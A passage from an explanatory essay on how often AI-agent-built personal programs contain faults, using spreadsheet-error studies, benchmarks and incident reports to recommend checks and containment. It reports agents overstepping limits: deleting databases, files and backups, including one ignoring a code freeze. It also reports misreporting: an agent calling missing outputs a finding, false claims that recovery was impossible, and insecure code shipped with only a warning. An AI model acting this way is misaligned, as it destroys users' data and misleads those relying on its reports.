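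Mechanical errors make up a small share partly because people notice them. Panko describes a 1984 study by Allwood in which students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. Six in ten were errors of execution, such as miscalculating, and the students caught 83% of these without prompting. Only 9% of all the errors were skipped steps, but the students caught none of them, so skipped steps made up 29% of the errors that remained. Wrong answers in a finished program are therefore more likely to come from something its builder never thought about than from a typing mistake.

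Two broader categories, slips and misunderstandings, are more useful for errors in a program that an agent builds. In a slip, the agent has the right rule but writes it incorrectly, for instance by subtracting a refund twice. In a misunderstanding, it correctly writes a rule that the user did not want. The savings fault would be a misunderstanding if the agent assumed that every incoming payment was income. A logic error can be either, depending on whether the agent had the right method.

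Agents probably make fewer slips than people do, or at least leave fewer behind. They do not tire or select the wrong cell, and they can run the program straight away and fix whatever crashes. There is less reason to expect fewer misunderstandings, because the translator who types a formula already knows which account is the savings account, while the agent has to find out.

### What agents get wrong in 2026

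Old figures are of little use here because agents have improved so quickly. Plotly, a company that sells data analysis software, has tested 71 AI models on 43 data analysis questions. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 20. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports that by November 2026, four models had passed all 43, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. No model had passed 39 or more before July 2026.

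The exam includes questions designed to catch careless analysts. GPT-4o got none of the five statistical traps right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five. On three questions about faulty data, the score rose from one to three. On five ambiguous questions, OpenAI's models had already improved from two correct answers to five by August 2025.

A model that answers all 43 questions correctly could still fail up to 7% of similar questions, by the rule that *n* clean runs leave a failure rate of up to 3/*n*. The four models with perfect scores are also the best of 71, so luck may have helped them a little. Plotly wrote the questions itself and could mark each answer right or wrong, whereas many of the translator's rules have no right answer until the translator supplies one.

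Spreadsheet tasks are a closer match. SpreadsheetBench is a set of 912 tasks collected from online spreadsheet help forums. An agent receives a spreadsheet and an instruction, and passes only if all the cells in the specified area match a correct version. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) quotes scores of 45.5% for ChatGPT Agent and 20% for Microsoft's Copilot. Both scores are for earlier systems and probably understate what the agents of late 2026 can do.

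Results are much worse on business software, where many of the rules are particular to one company. Specific Labs, an AI benchmarking company, licensed private code from real companies and set ten tasks in it, including work on billing and tax calculations. Each combination of model and agent software attempted each task eight times. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, according to *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). The 61% failure rate can't be applied directly to personal programs, because writing a small new program is easier than finding one's way around a large existing one.

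Nor does the 38.8% mean that the agent gets most individual decisions wrong. The compounding formula also works backwards. If an agent completes a share *S* of tasks without error, and each task requires *N* independent decisions, its error rate per decision is

*e* = 1 − *S*^(1/*N*)

With *S* = 38.8%, this gives an error rate per decision of 4.6% if a task takes 20 decisions, 2.3% if it takes 40 and 0.9% if it takes 100. Nobody has counted the decisions in these tasks, and an attempt can fail for reasons other than a wrong rule. Still, the calculation shows that an agent can fail most of its tasks even if its error rate per decision is no worse than that of people building spreadsheets.

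The research group Epoch AI ran a broader test, using its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to building interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no human help. Staff marked the results against a list of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

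Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The 65% from October is not a value of *e* either, because a model can miss a requirement, such as keeping a chart uncluttered, without making a factual error. Epoch's results are more useful for showing which kinds of work go wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that involve judgement. They dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

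One of the October failures closely resembled a silent error. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code still ran, and GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A tax program could go wrong in the same way if it skipped every bank entry it failed to read and then reported unusually low income for the month.

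The results of these tests fit the division into slips and misunderstandings. When the right behaviour is fully defined, agents can manage very large jobs. In *MirrorCode*, another Epoch project (O'Connell, 2026), AI rebuilt entire programs without access to the original source code. It had an existing program to match, so it did not have to guess what anyone wanted. Agents do much worse when they have to work out a company's conventions or judge what matters. The tests also differ in many other ways, such as the size of the job, so this evidence is only suggestive.

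### An estimate for the translator's program

One way to adapt the spreadsheet rate of 2% is to remove the errors that an agent is unlikely to make. In the first set of proportions above, 23% of errors are mechanical, 45% are logic errors and 31% are omissions. If an agent made no mechanical errors, the rate would be 1.54%, and the chance of at least one fault in 40 rules would fall only from 55% to 46%. If it made no logic errors either, the chance would be 22%, from omissions alone.

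This calculation has a serious weakness for agents. In the laboratory, an omission meant leaving out something that the word problem had stated. A current agent would seldom forget to multiply by three days when the instructions mention three days. Outside the laboratory, most omissions involve something that nobody stated, and experiments that give participants a complete problem cannot measure how often that happens.

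It therefore makes sense to give different error rates to the rules that the agent has been told, or can safely take from general knowledge, and to those that depend on unstated facts about the user. Suppose 25 of the 40 rules are of the former kind, and the agent gets 0.2% of them wrong, about the rate for lines of professional software after testing. The other 15 depend on things like which account holds the savings and which train journeys were for work. Suppose the agent guesses wrong on 5% of these. Both rates are assumptions, chosen only to show how the estimate behaves. The chance of at least one fault is then

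1 − 0.998^25 × 0.95^15

or about 56%. That is almost the same as the simple estimate of 55%, and the average number of faults is still 0.8. But 94% of the expected faults are now among the 15 rules that the translator never mentioned.

The chance of a fault depends almost entirely on how well the agent guesses the unstated rules. It drops to 18% if the agent gets 1% of them wrong, and rises to 80% if it gets 10% wrong. A good agent may do better than expected, because it knows more about tax than most freelancers and can ask about anything in the bank export that looks ambiguous. It may also do worse, because a request may give no hint that a fact is missing. The 40 rules also leave out any that nobody has thought of, such as the exchange-rate rule the program would need if the translator took on a client who pays in dollars.

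The translator can change these odds more easily than the agent can. With the original 5%, stating 12 of the 15 missing rules in the request would cut the chance of a fault from 56% to about 20%.

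## Why the builder's confidence is a poor guide

Suppose the translator runs the finished program on last month's bank export, and the set-aside amount looks about right. Whether that should reassure the translator depends on how often a faulty program would also produce an amount that looks right.

The estimate above put the chance of a fault at 56%. If sound programs always look right and four in five faulty ones do too, a program that looks right still has about a 50% chance of a fault. If half of the faulty programs look right, the chance is 39%. To bring it down to 11%, the translator would have to notice a problem in nine out of ten faulty programs. The translator would feel about equally confident in each case, so they need some other way to judge how reliable that confidence is. Researchers have found that builders' beliefs about their spreadsheets differed greatly from what the spreadsheets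 contained.

### Nine experienced developers

In 1987, Brown and Gould asked nine IBM employees with one to five years' experience to build three spreadsheets each from written problems. *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory* (Kruck and Sheetz) reports that the participants considered the problems simpler than their usual work and that most of them spent little time planning. All nine made at least one error, according to *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003). Yet when asked how confident they were in their spreadsheets, they answered "quite confident" on average.

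Accounts differ on how many of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong. Panko gives 63%, while Kruck and Sheetz give 44%. The 63% may count errors rather than spreadsheets, because the review by Powell and colleagues says that Brown and Gould observed 17 errors, and 17 is 63% of 27. For 63% of the spreadsheets to be wrong, every error would have to be in a different spreadsheet. More likely, some had two or more errors, and only 12 of the 27, or 44%, had any. This is an inference from the totals, but 44% is the safer figure to quote.

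"Quite confident" was four on a five-point scale, and Panko points out that this might mean only moderate confidence. So Panko asked people for a probability instead.

### Panko's two experiments

In the first experiment, 80 business-school students built a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers. All had taken two courses involving spreadsheets. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three. Afterwards, they estimated the probability that they or their group had made an error.

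If people judge their chance of error well, their average estimate should be close to the share of spreadsheets that are wrong. Students working alone put their chance of error at 18% on average, which would mean about six faulty spreadsheets among their 35, but 30 (86%) were faulty. Students in groups of three put it at 13%, which would mean about two among their 15, but four (27%) were faulty.

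The groups' estimates were closer to the truth because the groups made fewer errors, not because they were more modest. Their error rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of students working alone, but their estimate of it was only five points lower. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, in which accuracy falls a lot as a task gets harder but confidence falls only a little. Confidence is therefore a bad way to choose which programs to check, because builders feel almost as sure of the programs most likely to be wrong as they do of the rest.

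Panko counted students as overconfident if their estimate was below the error rate for the whole group, so even a student who said 5% and had made no error counted as overconfident. Panko does not report whether the more confident students did better than the others, and perhaps they did. But confidence persisted even after the students had seen the results. In one class, Panko asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had got it right, and well over half did.

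The second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, one for a harder version of the slow-cooker forecast and one for the bid for two walls described earlier. Before starting, 28 of them read in bold type that 80% of earlier students had got the forecast wrong and 40% had got the walls wrong. The other 27 received no warning. All 55 estimated their chance of error before and after building.

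| Group and task | Average estimate before building | Average estimate after building | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned, forecast | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Not warned, walls | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Warned, forecast | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Warned, walls | 53% | 34% | 46% |

The warning probably helped, but the evidence is modest. Two of the 27 unwarned students (7%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with seven of the 28 warned students (25%), so luck could account for much of the difference. The paper's text reports a significance level of 0.40, which would mean almost no evidence that the warning worked, but this is a misprint for the 0.040 in its table. The table's figure matches the reported test statistic (*z* = 1.78) if the test is only for an improvement. An exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.08.

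The warning also made the students' estimates more realistic. After building, the unwarned students put the chance of error in a single spreadsheet at 31%, and 69% of their spreadsheets were wrong. The warned students put it at 43%, and 57% of theirs were wrong. Panko instead compares these estimates with the share of students who got at least one spreadsheet wrong (93% of the unwarned and 75% of the warned), though each estimate was for a single spreadsheet.

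Building the spreadsheets then made both groups more confident. Across all the students, the average estimate fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. Some fall is reasonable, since people correct mistakes as they work. But the warned students' estimate for the walls started out realistic, at 53% against a true rate of 46%, and fell to 34% by the time they finished.

Panko also asked the students for the chance of an error in a single cell. Their average answer, 12.5%, was far too high and didn't fit their other answers. By the compounding formula in the previous section, a 12.5% error rate would give the 25-cell wall spreadsheet a 96.5% chance of containing an error, and the 42-cell forecast a 99.6% chance. (The paper prints the formula with 1 + *e* where it should have 1 − *e*, but the results are correct.) The students underestimated the risk of an error in the whole spreadsheet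 even though they overestimated it for each cell. A translator who checks the rules one at a time and finds each of them probably fine could also underestimate the risk of an error in the whole program.

Students greatly underestimated their own chance of error in both experiments. In the first, they thought other people would do worse than they had, but in the second they thought others would do better, so vanity is probably not the main explanation.

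### What keeps confidence high

One cause of overconfidence is a lack of feedback. Panko cites research finding that expert bridge players judge their chances well, while blackjack dealers judge theirs no better than anyone else. Both have seen a great many hands, but bridge players study how each hand turned out and dealers do not. In laboratory studies, people became less overconfident when researchers told them after each question whether they had been right. Spreadsheet builders seldom test their work systematically, so they seldom learn how often they are wrong.

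Using a spreadsheet is a poor substitute for testing it. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which 70 people built a spreadsheet and then changed some of the numbers to see what would happen. Only 13 corrected any errors while doing this, and some introduced new ones. The translator's monthly runs are no better as a test, because the translator will count a wrong total as another success if it looks normal.

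People also gain confidence from the mistakes they catch. *Errors in Spreadsheet Use* (Floyd and Pyun, 1987) reports on 14 experienced users who were videotaped entering and modifying spreadsheets. They made more than 450 errors, over 30 per person. Builders correct most such errors immediately, as Powell and colleagues note, and doing so makes them feel careful. Panko compares this to a simulator study in which ships' officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and grew more confident each time they avoided a collision.

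A caught mistake should often lower confidence, because it shows that the builder makes mistakes. A builder who catches 80% of mistakes and has fixed eight has probably missed two, and one who has fixed 16 has probably missed four. Error messages mostly reveal faults that stop the program from running, and the savings fault would never produce one. If the translator watches an agent deal with six error messages, the testing may therefore look more thorough than it is.

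A neat appearance raises trust as well. In an experiment by Reithel and colleagues (1996), which Panko describes, people looked at short and long spreadsheets with good or poor formatting. They had substantially more confidence in the long, well-formatted one than in the others, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. Panko suggests that people saw a spreadsheet too large to check easily, took the formatting as a good sign and stopped thinking about it.

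In hand-made work, a tidy layout is a reasonable sign that the contents are correct. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Kruck in which an expert rated students' spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from outputs. The best-rated spreadsheets had four errors on average and the worst-rated had 24. People who are careful with layout may well be careful with formulas too. But an agent can produce a tidy screen and a fluent summary whether or not it has the rules right, so neatness is probably much weaker evidence in an agent-built program.

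Overconfidence matters because anyone looking for errors has to decide when to stop, and a confident person stops early. They usually see no harm from stopping early and save some time, so they do it again. Thorne and Ball (2008) point out in *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* that although good methods for testing spreadsheets exist, an overconfident builder may never think of using one.

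### What people who build with AI report

There is less evidence on people who build software with AI, and most of it is self-reported. *Vibe Coding in Practice* reviewed 101 online sources and collected 132 descriptions of how people checked AI-written code, or failed to. In 36% of them, people skipped testing and review. In another 18%, they simply trusted the code, and in 10% they asked the AI to find its own mistakes. Only 29% described testing or editing by hand.

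These percentages do not show how common each habit is, because the researchers were looking for accounts of vibe coding. They treated minimal testing as a reason to include a source and left out experienced developers who never skipped their checks. The accounts are more useful for showing what the work feels like. Of 132 descriptions of the experience, 64% were about fast, easy success. The review suggests that this success creates an illusion that the code is correct, which would fit the rise in confidence Panko measured during building.

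General warnings that AI makes mistakes may not help much, because people already know that it does. In the survey of 162 vibe coders by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers, novices and professionals had similar opinions of AI-generated code, considering it useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. The groups differed more in how they dealt with the flaws. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, a larger share than in either other group, and non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again.

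Practice seems to matter more than job title. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people coded with and without AI, being a professional no longer predicted how often someone checked. People who coded more without AI checked more often. The researchers call the difference between knowing the risks and being able to deal with them a "perception–action gap", and present it as a hypothesis for others to test by observing what people do.

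The warning in Panko's experiment was more specific because it gave the failure rate for the task the student was about to do. A person can believe that AI-written code is often wrong and still feel sure about their own program.

Professionals have this problem too. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them professional developers. All but one had at some point accepted AI-written code in which they later discovered a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. Only a quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running the code. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and the rest skimmed it or ran it straight away.

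People who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more of these bugs, with a correlation of 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. One respondent approved a change after a quick skim because the AI model gave a tidy summary of the unusual cases it claimed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me", the respondent wrote. One developer kept code even though they expected to have to fix it, because they had already paid for the AI to generate it and did not want to waste the money.

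The 99.1% is the share of people who had ever accepted code from these tools and later found a bug in it. Someone who found a bug in one of a thousand accepted pieces of code would count, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI-written code is wrong. It also leaves out bugs that nobody found, so a lone user could truthfully report finding none and still have several.

Self-reports are also weak evidence because people may exaggerate how carefully they check. Those who remember many bugs may also be more willing to call themselves careless, which would produce a correlation even if careful reading prevented nothing. A spreadsheet study by Nardi and Miller gives reason for caution. Users said they put considerable effort into debugging, and Nardi and Miller concluded that users routinely found errors before the errors did real harm. Powell and colleagues identify this study as the one exception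 among studies that otherwise found errors to be a problem, and note that Nardi and Miller did not audit the spreadsheets.

A better test would repeat Panko's first experiment with agent-built programs. Researchers would ask people how likely their program is to contain a fault, and then examine it. Neither the two surveys nor the review did this. The results might be better than those for spreadsheets, because the agent is the builder, and a good agent may make fewer errors than a student. Confident users would then be right more often, as the groups of three were, but they would still need another way to find out which of their programs were faulty.

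### Decide on the checks before running the program

The translator can guard against overconfidence by deciding what to check, and when to stop, before seeing the program run. At that point the translator has not seen a tidy screen, watched the agent fix a string of errors or spent an afternoon on the project. In Panko's second experiment, students who knew the failure rate and had not yet started building gave the most accurate estimates.

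There is also some evidence that written guidance helps. Powell and colleagues report that Kruck gave some students one of three short lists of advice, about planning, formulas or testing. Students without a list made 6.4 errors on average, and those with one made between 4.2 and 4.6, roughly 30% fewer. The support for this rule is indirect, because nobody in that experiment used an agent and the lists contained general advice rather than checks for a particular program. But the rule takes little effort to follow and requires no programming knowledge. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, the typical non-developer agreed as readily as the typical professional that they define tests or checks before or while prompting.

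For the translator, it could work like this:

- Before opening the program, write down which months to check and which awkward transactions to look up, such as a transfer from savings, a refund and a payment that covers two invoices. Write the correct result next to each one.
- Stop when a single version of the program gets everything on the list right.
- If anything is wrong, ask the agent to fix it and go through the whole list again. Add two more checks of the same kind, because one misunderstanding often affects several rules.
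- Add a check at any time, but never remove one because the program seems to be working.

Under this rule, the translator can still add a check if something feels wrong, but a feeling that everything is fine changes nothing. The stopping point also helps a nervous user, who might otherwise keep checking a harmless program for days. The list's length should depend mainly on how much damage a wrong answer could do.

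## What an error could cost and how to limit the damage

How much checking a program needs depends mainly on what its faults could do. The estimated 56% chance of a fault isn't enough to decide whether the translator's list of checks should have five items or fifty, because it counts a fault that changes nothing the same as one that leaves the translator thousands of euros short.

### What spreadsheet errors turned out to cost

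Most auditors have counted errors without measuring their effects. In their impact study, Powell and colleagues measured how much errors changed the results of spreadsheets from two consulting firms, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Five volunteers at each organisation supplied one spreadsheet apiece, which they were supposed to have built recently and to understand well. Two researchers audited every spreadsheet separately, pooled their findings and discussed them with the person who had built it. They then corrected each confirmed error and measured the change in what they judged to be the most important result that depended on it.

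The audits raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors. Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell contained the same value as the right one. The other 70 affected at least one result. The paper's text misprints 117 as 177 at one point. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, repeats the 177 and gives 79 errors with an effect, but the tables in both papers add up to 117 and 70.

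Most of the effects were small. Of the 66 errors whose effects the researchers could express as percentages, 47 changed a result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. The largest error in dollar terms was $110.5 million, and seven of the 25 spreadsheets contained at least one error of more than $1 million.

The number of errors in a spreadsheet was a poor predictor of the damage. The spreadsheet with the most errors had 44, the largest of which changed a result by about $217,000, while the one with the $110.5 million error had only seven. Someone who fixes six of seven errors may therefore have removed almost none of the risk.

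These proportions may not apply to agent-built programs. Powell and colleagues suggest that so many errors were harmless because builders watch their key results and correct errors that distort them. The translator can correct only mistakes they would recognise. They might spot a set-aside amount that is ten times too large, but probably not one that is 10% too small.

One of the consulting firms had no errors in any of its five spreadsheets, which the researchers called "works of art". Croll calculates that if a quarter of all spreadsheets were free of errors, a firm would produce five clean ones by luck about one time in a thousand. This slightly overstates the evidence against luck, since Croll chose the firm after seeing its results and the volunteers may have submitted their best work, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. Croll infers that several people must have checked every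 cell repeatedly, but neither paper is based on observing how the firm worked. Powell and colleagues mention only highly educated staff and a culture that demands excellence.

The care people took with the spreadsheets Powell and colleagues studied did not seem to match what was at stake, though this is only their impression, since they did not measure risk. One of the best spreadsheets assigned nurses and doctors to shifts, where staff would almost certainly catch a mistake before it did any harm. A financial firm was calculating tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error. Most of the builders had done no testing as such, and they most often cited lack of time as the reason they didn't build better spreadsheets. People in a hurry are unlikely to adjust how carefully they check their work unless they first consider how much harm an error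 could do.

### Why some slips become disasters

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has spent two decades collecting news reports of spreadsheet failures, which it calls "horror stories". *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) cleans up and extends the collection, and sorts 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 by cause. Ordinary mistakes account for 71 of them: 35 errors in formulas or logic, 19 in data entry, and 17 in copying, sorting or moving data. Another 12 involved hidden data, which stays in a file although the sender can't see it.

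Two of the cases began with similar mistakes. In 2003, a trader at the energy company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste error that put the company's bids for power contracts out of line. The bids were binding, and the mistake cost $24 million. In 2026, a row shifted in the Excel file that California used to distribute education money, and Sutter County received about $105 million instead of $25 million. The extra $80 million was more than three times TransAlta's loss, but the error did far less harm because the payment could be reversed and the county noticed the mistake and returned the money.

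In the most serious of the hidden-data cases, a UK Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghans who had applied for resettlement. The 2022 leak came from hidden rows in the file and involved no calculation. The government secretly resettled people it judged to be in danger, at a reported cost ranging from hundreds of millions to billions of pounds. A court order kept the story out of the news for almost two years.

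Thorne and Collins conclude that the severity of the consequences depended on what people used the spreadsheet for, and rarely on the size of the error. The cases fit this conclusion well, but it is an interpretation of individual stories rather than a statistical result. The collection also includes a failure only if somebody traced it to a spreadsheet and somebody else reported it. If a thousand people make the same slip and ten of them are setting tax rates or bidding for contracts, only those ten are likely to make the news. The collection therefore cannot show how often errors do harm, or how often an important spreadsheet contains an error and nothing happens. It also has almost nothing on private life, because newspapers don't report that a translator saved too little for tax.

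The impact study has the opposite strengths. It is small, but the researchers examined spreadsheets without knowing whether anything had gone wrong, and 40% of the errors they found had no effect. Together, the two sources suggest that most errors do little damage, and that the serious ones can look like the rest until someone acts on them.

### Four questions about a program

A user can judge what is at stake without reading any code, by asking four questions about the worst result that could plausibly happen:

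1. Would anyone notice a wrong result, and how soon? In one of Thorne and Collins's cases, somebody at the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com typed an account number into the field for the amount of a refund and sent a customer A$10.5 million. Nobody noticed for seven months, because nobody compared the payment with the refund.
2. Could the user undo the damage? Sutter County could, and TransAlta could not.
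3. Would it affect anyone else? The Afghan applicants had no say in how the Ministry handled its spreadsheet, and no way to check it.
4. Can the program act, or does it only advise? When a program only displays a number, a person still has a chance to doubt it before anything happens.

The first two answers set the starting level of checking. Light checking is enough if the user would soon notice a wrong result and could undo it. The program needs moderate checking if only one of those is true, and full checking if neither is. The level rises by one if an error would harm other people, and by another if the program acts without the user's confirmation. Any program that could cause serious injury needs full checking, whatever the other answers are.

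Light checking means trying the program on a few real examples and fixing faults as they appear. Moderate checking adds written requirements and a list of correct answers from another source. Full checking adds all the later steps and help from someone who knows the subject. If no such person is available, the user should not rely on the program for a purpose that needs full checking.

| Program | Would anyone notice? | Could the user undo it? | Does it affect others? | Does it act? | Checking |
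|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | Yes, within days | Yes | No | No | Light |
| Translator's program, showing the set-aside amount | Probably not before the tax bill | Mostly | No | No | Moderate |
| The same program, moving the money itself | Probably not before the tax bill | Mostly | No | Yes | Full |
| Script that renames the only copies of family photos | Perhaps not for months | No | Yes | Yes | Full |
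| Medication log that shows when the next dose is due | Perhaps not | No | Possibly | No | Full |

The translator's program is rated moderate because a wrong set-aside amount is easy to miss but fairly easy to put right. The money stays in the translator's own accounts, and they owe the same tax whatever the program shows. If they set aside €600 too little, they lose only what it costs to find €600 quickly. The rating would change if the translator started copying the program's income total into their tax return. Even with the same code, a payment missing from that total would then make the return false, possibly leading to interest and a penalty, and the translator would have good reason to move up to full checking.

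Nobody has tested these levels, and a careful person could draw the lines elsewhere. They mainly help the user think about the consequences of an error before getting attached to the program.

When an error would only cost money, a rough calculation shows how much time is worth spending to prevent it. In the earlier estimate, stating 12 of the missing rules cut the translator's chance of a fault from 56% to about 20%, a reduction of 36 percentage points. If about 60% of faults affect a result, as in the impact study, the chance of a fault that affects a result falls by about 22 points. If writing down the rules takes an hour and the translator values that hour at €40, it is worth spending when such a fault would cost more than about €185 (€40 divided by 0.216).

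Suppose the program overlooks six payments of €2,000 from one client during the year. At a 30% set-aside rate, the translator ends up €3,600 short, and borrowing that for six months at 10% interest costs €180. An hour of checking is about right, and a week would be far too much. The inputs are guesses, but the €180 would have to change by a factor of ten or more to justify a very different effort. This calculation doesn't suit the medication log, where a small chance of a terrible outcome matters more than the average.

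### Limits that do not depend on the agent

Containment means restricting what software can reach, to limit the damage a fault can do. It is often quicker than checking, and it protects against faults nobody has thought of. It has to cover the agent while it builds the program, as well as the finished program. Yi points out in *Personalized Software* that the user doesn't know which operations the agent will perform, and that nobody has reviewed the code it writes. Yi recommends running both the agent and the program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which software can reach only what the user has allowed.

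An agent can break an instruction, so instructions alone do not limit the damage it can do. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

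The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database. After an accident, a user should look for recovery options in the documentation or ask a person rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one. Like working on a copy, this protects the data better than any instruction, because an agent that misunderstands its task still can't reach the live data. The translator can do the same by giving the agent access only to a folder with a copy of three months of bank exports.

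The copy has to be truly separate, however. In September 2026, a coding agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analysed stock options. The test folder contained Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. It also wrecked the project's file history, and there was no remote backup. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had explicitly told the agent to change only the copy, though nobody has independently verified the account. Keeping the copy on a different computer, or in a sandbox without access to the rest of the disk, would have prevented the damage.

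When a program needs the real data, the next best option is read-only access, which lets it open the files but not change or delete them. The operating system or the online service should enforce this, because a rule inside the program is only more code that the agent wrote. The translator can go further by downloading the bank export by hand once a month, so that the program never connects to the bank. This takes two minutes and prevents a fault in the program from moving money.

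A program that has to change things, such as a script that renames photos, should first show a preview listing every change it would make, then wait for approval. Even a user who doesn't read the whole list can check the total. If they expect to rename 300 photos and the preview lists 4,000, something is wrong.

Limiting how much a program can do reduces the damage from an error when nobody is watching. A script that cleans up files could stop before it touches more than 500 of them, and it could move unwanted files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. If a program buys things or uses a paid online service, the user can set a monthly spending limit with the bank or the provider, where a fault in the program can't raise it.

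Backups are the last defence, but they don't help if the agent can delete them too. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up, with a single command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the hosting company stored the backups on the same volume as the data and didn't ask for confirmation, so the command deleted both. The start-up had to rebuild what it could by hand.

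William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. In November 2026, he asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, went to lunch, and came back to find a current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes gone. Cross reports that Baude restored everything from the version history that Dropbox keeps on its own servers, where the agent could not reach it. A user who relies on a similar backup should try restoring one file before giving an agent access, because many people don't discover that a backup doesn't work until they need it.

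These accidents don't show how likely another one is, because agents have millions of users and people share stories of lost files far more readily than they report that nothing went wrong. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on an investigation into "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in OpenAI's Codex. The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox. In some cases, the agent tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, which normally holds all their documents. The risk in any one session is probably small, but making a copy and a backup takes a few minutes, far less time than replacing a year of notes.

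Containment can also change a program's rating. If the photo script shows a preview and waits for approval, it no longer acts by itself, and a working backup lets the user undo its mistakes. If the previews are also short enough to read, the user would soon notice a mistake, so the script needs only moderate checking. It would need only light checking if the photos didn't matter to the rest of the family too. If the previews are too long to read, a mistake could still go unnoticed for months, so the script still needs full checking.

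### Keeping the program off the public web

An error can also expose private data. Suppose the translator wants to see the set-aside amount on their phone, and the agent offers to put the program on a website. A weak password check could then expose the bank data to strangers, who can find and use faults that would never have affected the translator.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, measured how common such faults are. They collected 9,041 open-source applications for which Claude Code or Lovable, another AI tool for building software, had written at least 90% of the code. They then randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible security problems, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Two of the researchers checked the remaining candidates against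 the code and the live site, and kept only those both considered exploitable.

The remaining 1,186 vulnerabilities were spread across 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. The most widespread kind, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or change data they have no right to. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information this way. In another application, the agent left a note to add the password check later but never added it, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in.

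Small programs had vulnerabilities too. The 15 applications with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 each, compared with 12.4 for those with more than 20,000 lines, but the small ones had almost four times as many per thousand lines. Although 15 is a small sample, a lone user has little reason to assume that a short program is secure.

These faults are hard to notice because the program still works. More than half of the vulnerabilities involved security rules that the user had never mentioned, such as having the server check who is requesting data before sending it. The translator's unstated tax rules were the most likely to be wrong for the same reason, although the translator at least knows the right answers for those.

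Deng and colleagues also tested whether a better request helps. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again under eight conditions, three times each.

| Condition | Share of runs in which the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Same request, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
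| Same request, stating that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Same request, with a ready-made set of security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| Same request, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Adding one sentence telling the agent that the code must be ready for production more than halved the rate. Asking the agent to review its own work made almost no difference. The researchers think the detailed requests in the last row did badly because the agent followed the technical instructions too literally and used less of its own judgement about security. The translator should therefore still explain in detail what counts as income, but avoid prescribing how the program should store passwords.

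In about a fifth of the runs in which the vulnerability came back, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the danger but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. A user who sees a security warning in an agent's summary should assume that the problem still needs to be fixed.

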